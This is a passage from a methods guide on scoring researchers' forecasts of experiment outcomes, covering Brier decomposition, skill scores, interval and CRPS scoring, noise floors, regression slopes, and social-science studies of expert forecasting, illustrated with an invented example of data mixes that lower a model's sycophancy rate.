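Miscalibration compares each credence with the frequency in its group, so zero is ideal. Discrimination compares each group's frequency with the overall frequency of 50%, so a higher value is better. Base uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The score is miscalibration minus discrimination plus base uncertainty, or 0.030 − 0.045 + 0.25 = 0.235.

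Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same numbers, which is to replace each credence with the frequency in its group. Here, 90% becomes 70%, 60% becomes 40% and 20% stays the same. This lowers the Brier score from 0.235 to 0.205, and the difference of 0.030 is the part of the score due to miscalibration. Entering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and the difference of 0.045 between that and 0.205 is the discrimination.

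This researcher can tell likely results from unlikely ones to some extent but seems overconfident. Brier reported a similar pattern in 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, and half the time when it was 80% or more. Such a forecaster can improve quickly by learning to say 50% where they used to say 90%. Poor discrimination is harder to fix because the forecaster has to learn more about the subject. As Zhu and Ebert note, no statistical correction to the forecasts can improve it.

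With a short record, though, much of the apparent miscalibration may be due to chance. A perfectly calibrated researcher who made these 20 predictions would show miscalibration of about 0.025 on average, because the frequency in a small group rarely matches the credence exactly. The 0.030 in the table is barely higher. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the calculation also overestimates how much recalibrating would improve a forecaster's score. In the extreme case, where a researcher uses a different credence for every prediction, each group contains one statement, with a frequency of either 0% or 100%, and the "recalibrated" forecasts look perfect.

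Using only five or six credence levels, such as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, reduces this problem and makes the arithmetic easier. Researchers who prefer finer credences can group neighbouring ones, although the three parts may then not add up exactly. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide free software that chooses the groups automatically, by requiring that the estimated frequency never falls as the credence rises.

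### Measuring skill against a baseline

A Brier score of 0.235 may be good or bad, depending on how hard the questions were. The Brier skill score compares it with the score of a baseline forecast:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score).

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts no better than the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have a negative skill. In the invented record, a baseline of 50% for every statement gives a skill of 1 − 0.235/0.25, or 0.06. Brier's ten example rain forecasts scored 0.19 on his doubled scale, while a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency of rain scored 0.42, so the ten forecasts had a skill of 0.55.

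The choice of baseline can change how good a forecaster looks. Siegert recommends using whatever forecast people would use if they had no forecaster, and warns that a weak baseline exaggerates a forecaster's value. For mix A, the team could have based a forecast on its nine earlier data mixes. A result below 30% required lowering the rate by more than 10 points, which five of the nine had done, so the baseline credence would have been 56%. Its Brier score would have been 0.31, much better than the researcher's 0.5625.

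It is best to fix the baseline before the results arrive, because a 50% baseline chosen afterwards benefits from knowing that exactly half of the 20 statements came true. Dividing by a baseline score that depends on the outcomes can also make the skill score improper, even though the Brier score is proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) cites Murphy's finding that the benefit of misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. A team with few predictions can avoid the issue by subtracting the forecaster's Brier score from the baseline's instead of dividing.

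Comparing researchers who predicted different experiments can be misleading, even with a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same cases. A calibrated researcher who gives 95% to every statement has an expected Brier score of about 0.05, while an equally calibrated colleague working on questions that are really 50–50 has an expected score of 0.25.

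### How many predictions it takes

Evidence about calibration builds up slowly. A perfectly calibrated researcher who gives 70% to each of 20 independent statements should expect 14 to come true, but the observed frequency has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20), or about 10 percentage points. Anything from 10 to 18 true statements would be consistent with perfect calibration. The standard error falls to 4.6 points with 100 predictions and 2.3 with 400.

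The number of predictions a researcher needs depends on the size of the error they want to detect. For a researcher who always says 70%, the next table gives the number of independent predictions needed for an 80% chance of detecting each size of error with a standard test at the 5% level.

| How often the 70% statements really come true | Predictions needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 20 |
| 50% | About 45 |
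| 60% | About 170 |
| 65% | About 680 |

A researcher who collects twenty scored predictions a month could find gross overconfidence within a month or two. Detecting a 10-point error would take more than eight months, and a 5-point error nearly three years, even if the researcher made every prediction with 70% confidence.

Pooling predictions with different credences gives an earlier warning of overconfidence. The researcher rewords any prediction with a credence below 50% as its opposite, so 20% on "mix A will win" becomes 80% on "mix A won't win". In the invented record, the 20 credences add up to 16 expected successes, but the researcher had 13. A calibrated researcher would have 13 or fewer about 8% of the time, so this result is a reason to be a little less confident, but it doesn't prove overconfidence.

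Medical statisticians ask for much larger samples before they trust a model's predictions about patients. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 tests, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The simulation assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Even so, among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the estimated frequency of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% between tests.

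Riley and colleagues report a rule of thumb that a calibration curve needs at least 200 cases where the event happened and 200 where it didn't. They consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are distributed. Someone practising for their own benefit can act on weaker evidence than a hospital can, but they shouldn't redraw their calibration chart every week and adjust their predictions to each bump.

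Ranking colleagues by score also requires many predictions. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested a forecaster who knew every true probability against others whose forecasts contained random errors. One of these was off by 6.5 percentage points on average, yet beat the perfect forecaster in about 24% of contests with 50 questions. A laboratory that picked its best forecaster after 50 shared predictions could easily choose the wrong person.

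All these figures hold only if the predictions are independent. Predictions from one project rarely are, because they tend to fail together, like the overlapping questions in the maze questionnaire. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, *n* predictions provide as much evidence about calibration as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 20 predictions from one project count as about four, and the standard error at 70% rises from 10 points to 22. Four predictions from each of five unrelated projects would count as between 12 and 13.

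## Scoring predictions of effect sizes, rankings and other numbers

The researcher's yes-or-no forecast for mix A scored worse than a guess of 50%, although the measured rate was only 6 points from their median and well inside their interval. Their forecast of the rate itself does better on numerical scores. In this section, lower scores are better, except for rankings and correlations.

### Single numbers

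The simplest score is the absolute error, the distance between the forecast and the result. For mix A it is |25 − 31| = 6 percentage points. The researcher did better than a baseline forecast of "no change", or 40%, which would have missed by 9 points. But the 29% baseline taken directly from the nine earlier mixes would have missed by 2.

The main alternative is the squared error, which is 36 for the researcher and 81 for "no change". Squaring gives large misses more weight, and it also changes which forecast a researcher should report. Suppose someone thinks a new mix has a 60% chance of working and giving a rate of 25%, and a 40% chance of leaving the rate at 40%. They minimize their expected absolute error by reporting their median, 25%, and their expected squared error by reporting their mean, which is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 40, or 31%.

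| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (the median) | 6.0 | 90 |
| 31% (the mean) | 7.2 | 54 |

Forecasters scored on absolute error do best by reporting the median of their probability distribution. Raising a forecast by one point adds a point of error if the result is lower and removes a point if it is higher, so they gain by moving the forecast until the result is equally likely to fall above or below it. Under squared error, the best forecast is the mean, because distant results affect it more than near ones.

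A good forecaster can look bad when the score doesn't match the question. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and three forecasters. The statistician knew exactly how the values were generated and reported the true mean each day, while the pessimist always predicted 0.05 and the optimist always predicted 5. The pessimist had an average absolute error of 0.96, slightly better than the statistician's 0.97. Most days had low values and a few had very high ones, so the mean was well above the median. When the statistician reported the median instead, the error fell to 0.86.

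Similarly, *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018) reports that a naive method beat a statistical model on absolute error when both were applied to real data on infectious diseases. It notes that the model's forecasts were the best choice only for squared error.

Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the score in advance or name the quantity they want and use a score that matches it. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the median gain in machine-learning experiments and scored the predictions by absolute error, which is the matching score for a median. A prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) more specifically requests the median result of one run, rather than an average over seeds or a best case. A researcher can put the same words in the "quantity"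 row of their record.

### Pooling different metrics

A researcher who predicts rates of agreement one week and a language model's loss the next can't average the raw errors, because the units differ. One solution is to divide each error by the typical spread of results on that kind of experiment:

scaled error = |forecast − result| ÷ standard deviation of results.

The drops from the nine earlier mixes have a standard deviation of 6.5 points, so the scaled error for mix A is 6 ÷ 6.5, or 0.92. Suppose the same researcher predicted that another change would lower a model's loss by 0.03, but the loss fell by 0.01. If the effects of such changes typically vary by 0.04, the scaled error is 0.02 ÷ 0.04, or 0.5. The average of the two scaled errors is 0.71.

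*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* used this method to combine results from eight tasks that used three kinds of metric. It first flipped the sign wherever a lower score was better, so that a positive change always meant an improvement. It calculated the standard deviation from the results being scored, which works when everyone forecasts the same completed set. For a running record, it is better to calculate it from earlier experiments, so that the scale is fixed before the result arrives.

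Jaffe and Sherburn rescaled each task so that a naive solution scored 0 and the best human expert scored 1. A prediction error of 0.1 on this scale is a tenth of the gap between the two. This is easy to interpret, but if the expert barely beat the naive solution, a trivial error in the raw score will look large.

A researcher can also divide their average error by a baseline's average error on the same experiments. The result is called the relative mean absolute error, and a value below 1 beats the baseline. For mix A alone, it is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. Averaging before dividing matters because if mix A had changed nothing, the "no change" baseline would have had zero error, and that one experiment would have made an average of ratios infinite.

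Dividing the error by the result itself is more dangerous, because it rewards forecasts that are too low. Suppose a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. The expected percentage error is 38% for a forecast of 2%, 94% for 5% and 150% for 8%. Gneiting cites surveys in which about half of the businesses that responded used such percentage errors.

Logarithms suit quantities that people think of as ratios, such as how many times faster a new method trains. If a researcher predicts a twofold speed-up, the prediction is off by a factor of two whether the actual result is fourfold or onefold (no speed-up). The absolute errors are 2 and 1, but on a base-2 logarithmic scale both errors are 1. Logarithms also help when averaging ratios. The ordinary average of a doubling and a halving is 1.25, which suggests a gain, while the average of their logarithms is zero, which correctly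 means no change. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged their ratios this way, but had to replace zeros with a small positive number because zero has no logarithm.

A forecaster who reports medians doesn't need to adjust them for a log scale, because the median of the logarithm is the logarithm of the median. The same isn't true of the mean.

### Quantiles and intervals

The researcher's interval of 15% to 35% consists of two quantiles. They gave a 10% chance to a rate below 15% and a 90% chance to a rate below 35%. The *pinball loss* scores a single quantile. If the forecaster says that the quantile at level *α* is *r*, and the result is *y*, the loss is

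*α*(*y* − *r*) if *y* is at or above *r*, and (1 − *α*)(*r* − *y*) if *y* is below *r*.

For a forecast of the 90% quantile, the pinball loss adds a penalty of 0.9 for each point by which the result exceeds the forecast and 0.1 for each point by which it falls short. If forecasters report the quantile they believe, they expect results to fall short nine times as often as they exceed it, so the two penalty rates balance. At the median, both rates are 0.5, so the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

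| Quantile | Forecast | Loss when the result is 31% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 |

To score an interval as a whole, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the *interval score*. They write their scores as rewards, so the signs here are reversed. For an interval from *l* to *u* that should contain the result with probability 1 − *α*, the score is

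(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (distance by which the result lies outside the interval).

Lower scores are better, and both a wider interval and a result outside it raise the score. For an 80% interval, *α* is 0.2, so each point of width adds 1 and each point by which the result falls outside the interval adds 10. The rate for mix A fell inside the interval, so the score is the width, 20. A rate of 37% would have scored 20 + 10 × 2, or 40. If the researcher had predicted 24% to 26%, the result of 31% would have scored 2 + 10 × 5, or 52. An interval from 0% to 100% would always contain the result but would score 100.

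Counting how many intervals contain the result is a poor way to score interval predictions. Someone who knows nothing could get 80% coverage on ten experiments by giving an interval of 0% to 100% for eight and an extremely narrow one for the other two. Gneiting and Raftery demonstrated a subtler version of this problem with three methods of making 95% intervals for a simulated series. Over 100,000 forecasts, each method's intervals contained the result about 95% of the time.

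| Method | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the true uncertainty at each step | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Uses the same interval every time | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Minimizes average width | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The method with the narrowest intervals kept them narrow by shrinking them to a single point when the series was hardest to predict. It then missed by large amounts, which the interval score penalized. A researcher who gives every experiment an interval 20 points wide doesn't adjust the width at all, though a familiar experiment should get a narrower interval than a new one.

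### Whole distributions

The interval score takes no account of where inside the interval the result falls. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, uses the whole forecast. Imagine asking the researcher for the probability that the rate will be at or below every possible threshold, and calculating the Brier score of each answer. The CRPS is the area under those Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − *H*(*t*))² d*t*.

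Here *F*(*t*) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result at or below the threshold *t*, and *H*(*t*) is 1 if the result really was at or below *t* and 0 if it was not. An equivalent formula is easier to picture. If *X* and *X*′ are two independent random draws from the forecast,

CRPS = average of |*X* − *y*| − ½ × average of |*X* − *X*′|.

The first term is the typical distance between the forecast and the result. The second gives credit for uncertainty in the forecast, but widening the forecast also increases the first term, so exaggerating the uncertainty doesn't improve the score on average.

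For a normal curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Gneiting and Raftery give a formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell. With *z* = (*y* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*,

CRPS = *σ*[*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2*φ*(*z*) − 1/√π],

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of *z*. The researcher's forecast matches a normal curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7.8. The result was 6 points higher, so *z* is 0.77, and the CRPS is 7.8 × 0.459, or about 3.6 percentage points.

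The CRPS of a single number stated with certainty is its absolute error, so "no change" scores 9. A forecast centred on 40% with the researcher's standard deviation of 7.8 would have scored 5.6. Stating uncertainty therefore accounts for 3.4 points of the researcher's improvement over "no change", and having a better centre accounts for the other 2.

A forecaster can also work out what score to expect. If a normal forecast is well calibrated, its CRPS averages *σ*/√π, which here is 4.4. The researcher's 3.6 was slightly better than that, so the result was unsurprising given their forecast. But their Brier score on the yes-or-no question was 0.56, three times the 0.19 expected from a calibrated forecast of 75%.

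The next table compares the researcher with both baselines. The baseline from earlier mixes uses the interval for those mixes, 19% to 39%, which also matches a normal curve with a standard deviation of 7.8.

| Score | Researcher (median 25%) | Earlier mixes (median 29%) | "No change" (40%, stated as certain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 80% interval score | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| CRPS | 3.6 | 2.0 | 9 |
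| Brier score for "below 30%" | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0 |

The "no change" forecast received a perfect Brier score because it assigned zero probability to a rate below 30%, and the actual rate was just above 30%. But it was the worst of the three forecasts on every score for numerical predictions.

A researcher who records only a median and an 80% interval can approximate the CRPS without assuming a normal curve. The CRPS equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantiles. Averaging over only the three recorded quantiles gives 2 × (1.6 + 3.0 + 0.4) ÷ 3, or 3.3, which is close to 3.6.

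Homemade scores for distributions can reward overconfidence. One intuitive score, the probability that the forecast put close to the result, is improper. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure whose stated spread was too narrow. They multiplied every spread by the same factor and looked for the factor that gave the best average score. That factor was about 1.6 under the CRPS and 2.4 under the log score. Under the homemade score it was 0.02, which would have made the forecasts far more overconfident.

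The log score is proper for numerical forecasts too, but it depends only on the height of the forecast's curve at the exact result. The CRPS is probably the better choice for most experiments, because it also gives credit for probability placed near the result and is in the same units as the prediction.

### Rankings

To score a ranking, a researcher can split it into pairs and count how many are in the right order. For example, a researcher might predict the order A, B, C, from lowest rate to highest, when the actual order is B, A, C. The researcher is wrong about A and B but right that both would have lower rates than C, so the pairwise accuracy is 2 out of 3.

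*Kendall's tau* puts the same information on a scale from −1 to 1:

tau = (correct pairs − incorrect pairs) ÷ all pairs.

Here tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or one third. A perfect ranking scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. Researchers also use Spearman's correlation, which compares the positions in the two lists. It is 0.5 for the same ranking, so values of the two measures aren't comparable.

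Ranking three options provides very little evidence of a researcher's skill at prediction. Three of the six possible orders get at least two of the three pairs right, so a random guess does that well half the time. It gets the whole order right one time in six. With ten options there are 45 pairs, and a random order has a Kendall's tau between −0.5 and 0.5 about 95% of the time.

Tau also counts every pair equally, although misordering two nearly identical options hardly matters. If the team is using the ranking to choose an option, *regret* is a better measure. It is the difference between the best result and the result of the chosen option. Someone who followed the researcher's ranking would have picked mix A and got a rate of 31% instead of the best mix's 27%, a regret of 4 points. Picking at random would have given an average regret of 4.3 points, so the ranking barely helped with the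 choice.

Wang and colleagues likewise note that a good overall ranking doesn't guarantee finding the few best candidates, so they also measured how much a team would lose by running only a model's top three experiments out of sixteen.

### What correlations hide

A correlation measures whether predictions and results rise and fall together, not whether the predictions are the right size. The three mixes lowered the rate by 9, 13 and 4 points. A researcher who had predicted drops of 27, 39 and 12 points would have a perfect correlation of 1, despite exaggerating every effect threefold and missing by 17 points on average.

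Wang and colleagues had a language model predict how 71 changes would affect the training of a small model, OLMo3-190M, first with no records of past experiments and then with records from other training setups. With the records, the language model ranked the changes better, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.72 to 0.78. But its estimates of the size of their effects got slightly worse, with the average absolute error growing from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text).

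Correlations can also look impressive because the starting points differ. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) studied forecasts of the US economy by business economists and others. They report R², the square of the correlation, which is the share of variation that a straight line accounts for. For one set of forecasts of yearly gross national product, R² was 0.97. For the same forecasters' predictions of the yearly change, it was only 0.41. The economy was growing steadily, so anyone who knew last year's figure could predict the next one closely.

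The same could happen to a researcher who predicts final accuracies on ten benchmarks where the untreated model scores from 20% to 90%. Even a prediction of no change on every benchmark would correlate strongly with the results. Correlating the predicted changes from baseline with the actual changes avoids this.

Correlation is still useful for choosing between many ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* points out that, if predictions and results follow a simple bell-curve model, the correlation equals the share of the best idea's gain over the average idea that a forecaster's first choice will achieve on average. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.7 would get about 70% of that gain, even if all their predictions were far too large. Researchers should therefore report the correlation alongside an error score, so that readers can see how accurate the predictions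 are in both order and size.

### The noise floor

Mincer and Zarnowitz describe each result as the sum of a part that is predictable in principle and a random shock that nobody could predict. The size of the shock sets a noise floor, the error that would remain even for a forecaster who knew the true average result.

In the sycophancy example there are two sources of noise. The first comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. For a rate of 31% on 500 prompts, the sampling error is

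√(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 500) = 0.021, or about 2.1 percentage points.

The second is the variation between training runs with different seeds. Assuming this has a standard deviation of 3 points and is independent of the first, the total standard deviation is √(2.1² + 3²), or about 3.6 points. If the team estimates the seed spread by repeating both the training and the test, the estimate may already include some sampling error, which this formula would count twice.

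Even a forecaster who knew the true average rate for mix A would have an average absolute error of about 2.9 points and an average CRPS of about 2.1, and would miss by 6 points or more about one time in ten. The researcher's error was therefore larger than noise usually produces, but noise alone could explain it.

The order of mixes A and B is even less certain. They were 4 points apart, and with this much noise, two equally good mixes would differ by at least 4 points in more than a third of comparisons.

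Because of the noise, a well-calibrated 80% interval for a single run also has to extend at least 4.6 points (1.28 × 3.6) either side of the median, however well the researcher understands the data. The interval of 15% to 35% implied a total standard deviation of 7.8 points. Removing the noise leaves about 6.9 points (√(7.8² − 3.6²)) of uncertainty about what the mix does on average, which is the only part that more knowledge could reduce.

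To lower the floor, the team can run more seeds or use more prompts. Averaging four seeds on the same 500 prompts would halve the seed part to 1.5 points and reduce the total to 2.6. Using 2,000 prompts with one seed would only reduce it to 3.2. Forecasters have to specify which measurement they are predicting, because the interval should be narrower for a four-seed average than for a single run.

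Researchers rarely know the floor, which is the error that even a perfect forecaster would make because results vary between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated theirs by repeating experiments, but *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* ran each idea once and acknowledges that a perfect forecaster's score is unknown. Repeating even a few typical experiments gives a rough estimate of the floor, which can keep a researcher from trying to learn from errors that were only noise.

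### The two regression slopes

A researcher who has made enough numerical predictions can plot them against the results and fit a straight line to see whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate effects. The answer depends on whether the line predicts the results from the predictions or the predictions from the results.

| Experiment | Predicted drop | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 0 points |
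| 2 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 3 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 4 | 15 points | 20 points |

This forecaster is calibrated, because the drop averaged 5 points when they predicted 5 and 15 points when they predicted 15. A regression of the results on the predictions has a slope of 1.

The predictions can also be grouped by result. The forecaster predicted 5 when the actual drop was 0, an average of 10 when it was 10, and 15 when it was 20. A line fitted to estimate predictions from results has a slope of only 0.5. Making the predictions more extreme would make them worse, even though this slope makes the forecaster look too timid about big effects.

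The same thing happens to every calibrated forecaster who isn't perfect. Let *f* be the forecast, *y* the result and *e* the error, so that *y* = *f* + *e*. If results average out to the forecast at every level of *f*, the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. The covariance of *f* and *y*, which measures how much they vary together, is then just the variance of *f*, and the variance of *y* is var(*f*) + var(*e*). A fitted line's slope is the covariance divided by the variance of whichever variable the line starts from:

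slope of results on predictions = var(*f*) ÷ var(*f*) = 1

slope of predictions on results = var(*f*) ÷ (var(*f*) + var(*e*)), which is less than 1.

The largest results tend to come from experiments where something unforeseen, including noise, pushed the result up. Forecasters can't know in advance which experiments these will be, so their forecasts for them are too low on average.

Multiplying the two slopes gives cov(*f*, *y*)² ÷ (var(*f*) × var(*y*)), which is R². This holds for any forecaster, calibrated or not, so you can calculate one slope from R² and the other slope. In the example, R² is 0.5.

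Noise alone can push the slope of predictions on results well below 1. The drops from the nine earlier mixes had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If the noise had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the standard deviation of the true average effects was about 5.4. Someone who knew every true effect exactly would still get a slope of 5.4² ÷ 6.5², or 0.69. Their R² would also be 0.69, the highest any forecaster could expect in experiments this noisy.

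Mincer and Zarnowitz regressed results on predictions, because the predictions come first, and tested whether the line had a slope of 1 and passed through zero. They also showed that calibrated forecasts must vary less than the results do, so good forecasts normally underestimate big changes. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* instead regresses predictions on results and treats slopes below 1 as evidence that language models underestimate effects, but such slopes alone aren't enough to show this.

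When results are regressed on predictions, a slope below 1 shows that the predictions are too extreme. If a researcher's long record had a slope of 0.6 and the line passed through zero, they would do better to cut a predicted drop of 15 points to 9. Mincer and Zarnowitz found slopes between 0.68 and 0.77 for three sets of forecasts of yearly changes in gross national product, and suspected that errors in the starting figures had lowered them. A machine-learning team can have the same problem if it measures the untreated model badly, bases its predictions on that measurement and later calculates the actual change from a better measurement.

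The fitted line also divides the average squared error into three parts:

(average error)² + (1 − slope)² × var(*f*) + (1 − R²) × var(*y*).

The first part is a constant bias, which the researcher can remove by shifting every forecast by the same amount. The second comes from forecasts that are too extreme or too close to the average, and shrinking or stretching them removes it. The third remains after both corrections, and reducing it takes better knowledge of the subject or less noise. In one set of consumer-spending forecasts that Mincer and Zarnowitz examined, raising every forecast by the same amount would have removed 76% of the squared error. The second and third parts made up 12% each.

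A researcher needs a fairly long record before correcting their forecasts in this way. With 20 independent predictions and an R² of 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.24, so a perfectly calibrated researcher could easily get a slope anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5.

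## What social scientists found when they collected forecasts of their studies

Few researchers have made enough predictions of their own to measure these biases reliably. Economists and psychologists have instead asked many people to forecast the same experiments. Their results show how accurately trained researchers predict studies in their own field. However, the studies were about people, and most of the forecasters were predicting someone else's experiment.

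### Forecasting how hard people would work

For *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), the economists DellaVigna and Pope paid nearly 10,000 online workers a dollar each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair of presses. The experiment had 18 treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions. In some, workers earned a bonus for every 100 points. In others, the bonus came later or went to a charity. A few offered no bonus and tried to motivate workers in other ways, such as comparing them with their peers.

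DellaVigna and Pope asked 314 economists and psychologists to forecast the average score in 15 of the treatments, and 208 forecast all 15. The experts first saw the average scores from the other three treatments, in which workers earned no bonus, 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. They could see from these benchmarks roughly how many points workers score and how strongly workers respond to money.

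DellaVigna and Pope had to run the experiment before the survey so that they could show the experts benchmark results. They prevented leaks by leaving the data with a research assistant and not looking at the other 15 results until the experts had answered. A laboratory can do the same when a run finishes before everyone has recorded a forecast.

Five randomly chosen respondents would each receive $1,000 minus 1/200 of their mean squared error. Someone who missed by 100 points on every treatment would get $950, and someone who missed by 300 would get $550. Because the penalty is based on squared error, people do best by reporting the mean they expect. DellaVigna and Pope decided against paying the five most accurate forecasters because a contest can encourage people to take risks, since an unusual forecast has a better chance of coming first even if it is worse on average.

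### Individual and average forecasts

The average of the 208 forecasts was accurate. Its correlation with the actual scores was 0.77, and it missed by about 5% of the typical score. It was off by more than 200 points for only one treatment, which offered very low pay. Individual experts' forecasts were considerably less accurate, but averaging even a few of them removed most of the difference.

| Forecast | Average absolute error |
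|---|---|
| One expert | 169 points |
| Average of 5 experts | 114 points |
| Average of 20 experts | 99 points |
| Average of all 208 experts | 93 points |

Averaging forecasts helps when people err in opposite directions. If two experts predict 1,700 and 2,100 points and the result is 1,950, they miss by 250 and 150, but their average misses by only 50. If both are too high, the average is too high. The last row of the table is 93 points, not close to zero, because the experts shared some errors.

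Over all 15 treatments, the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the experts. But on any one treatment, about 37% of them beat the average, usually different people each time. Beating the average of one's colleagues on a single experiment is therefore very weak evidence of forecasting skill.

The experts' forecasts varied less than the results did. The slope of predictions on results was 0.53, though this slope is below 1 even for calibrated forecasters. If the 0.53 figure covers the same 15 treatments as the correlation, the slope of results on predictions is 0.77² ÷ 0.53, or about 1.1, so the differences the experts predicted as a group were close to the right size.

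DellaVigna and Pope also collected forecasts from PhD students, undergraduates, business students and online workers. The online workers made much larger errors than the experts, mainly because many of them underestimated scores across all treatments. But they ranked the treatments as well as the experts did. In every group, individual forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.4 with the results. The rank correlation for the average forecast was 0.83 among experts and 0.95 among online workers.

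Newcomers to machine learning may not rank a team's ideas as well as its senior researchers do. Almost everyone has some experience of what makes people work harder, but few people outside the field have any intuition about data mixes.

### Seniority, knowledge and track record

Experts with higher academic standing were not more accurate. Associate and full professors made slightly larger errors than assistant professors, and PhD students did about as well as assistant professors. Experts who had published on the topic of a treatment forecast its result no better than those who hadn't, and DellaVigna and Pope could rule out an advantage of more than 8 points. The experts had wrongly expected the most cited researchers to be more accurate than the rest and PhD students to be less accurate.

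Forecasters' accuracy on one other treatment, in which workers earned 4 cents per 100 points, was a better guide to their accuracy on the rest. Experts who were 100 points more accurate than other experts on that treatment were about 9 points more accurate on the rest. The same comparison gave a difference of about 24 points among students and 31 among online workers.

DellaVigna and Pope combined this measure with others, such as confidence and time spent on the survey, to pick the most promising fifth of the students. The average forecast of that fifth missed by 73 points, compared with 95 for the experts in the same analysis. The best fifth of the online workers also missed by 73. The method did not find a better subgroup among the experts, probably because they differed less in skill. A laboratory whose members have similar training may also have trouble identifying its better forecasters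 this way.

### When a null result is news

*Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) argued that social scientists should routinely collect forecasts, partly because a record of expectations would make it harder to dismiss findings in hindsight, especially null results. Researchers normally compare a result with zero, so a study that finds no effect seems uninformative, and journals rarely publish it. If experts had expected a large effect, the same result would contradict their forecasts and so be worth knowing.

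In the sycophancy example, mix C lowered the rate of agreement by 4 percentage points. The noise in one run is about 3.7 points, so the team can't distinguish this from no effect. But suppose colleagues had forecast an average drop of 12 points. The result is then 8 points short of the forecast, or about 2.2 standard deviations, and the team has fairly good evidence that C works less well than people thought. (This treats the untreated rate of 40% as exact.)

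Economists have published null results alongside forecasts. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Example Research using the SSPP* lists a study by Deshpande and Dizon-Ross on whether parents invest less or more in a child who can expect government benefits as an adult. The *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal, published it in 2023 under a title that begins "The (Lack of) Anticipatory Effects".

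Forecasts can also show which part of a result is surprising. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, describe an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many returned them. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets with no money, 69% of those with $13 and 66% of those with $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists predicted the rate for the $94 wallets correctly but overestimated the rate for wallets with no money by 30 percentage points, so they missed the main finding, that people returned wallets more often when they held more money.

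Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers that included forecasts and found that results differed significantly from the average forecast more often than from zero. This doesn't mean that most of those results were discoveries. If forecasters habitually overestimate effects, null results will repeatedly contradict their forecasts and should eventually stop being surprising. A forecast adjusted for that habit is a fairer standard.

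The 2019 proposal also suggests using forecasts to choose which experiments to run. In its example, a team has a dozen ideas for recruiting a more diverse police force but only enough participants to test three. If the team has scored its members' forecasts for several years, it can give more weight to the members with the best records. It can then drop the ideas they consider least promising, or test the ones it would learn most from. Evans and colleagues report that some ways of combining forecasts pick the better of two policies more often than chance, though they describe accuracy on certain tasks as weak to moderate.

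### What a forecaster sees on the platform

The proposal led to the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers post surveys about studies whose results are not yet known. Each open survey is listed with a short description, a closing date and an estimated length, usually between 5 and 20 minutes. Forecasters read an explanation of the study and predict its results numerically. Recent surveys have covered how laptop repair prices depend on what the customer says, and how one-off cash grants affect small businesses in Iraq.

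The Social Science Prediction Platform links each person's forecasts across studies, so it can measure that person's accuracy over time. Its *Newsletters* describe a public leaderboard, where people can choose to show their names, and a panel of paid forecasters who answer surveys regularly. Thanks to the panel, a survey typically gets about 50 responses. An advertisement that DellaVigna (2025) shared offered panel members $400 a year, plus $300 for high accuracy.

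Before the platform opened, *Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) tested whether the form of a question changes the answers. The researchers asked 106 people, mostly academics and other researchers, to forecast three field experiments still under way: home visits to encourage HIV testing in Mozambique, teacher training in Rwanda, and cash and other aid for poor households in Burkina Faso. They randomly varied four features of the survey and expressed every forecast in standard deviations of the outcome.

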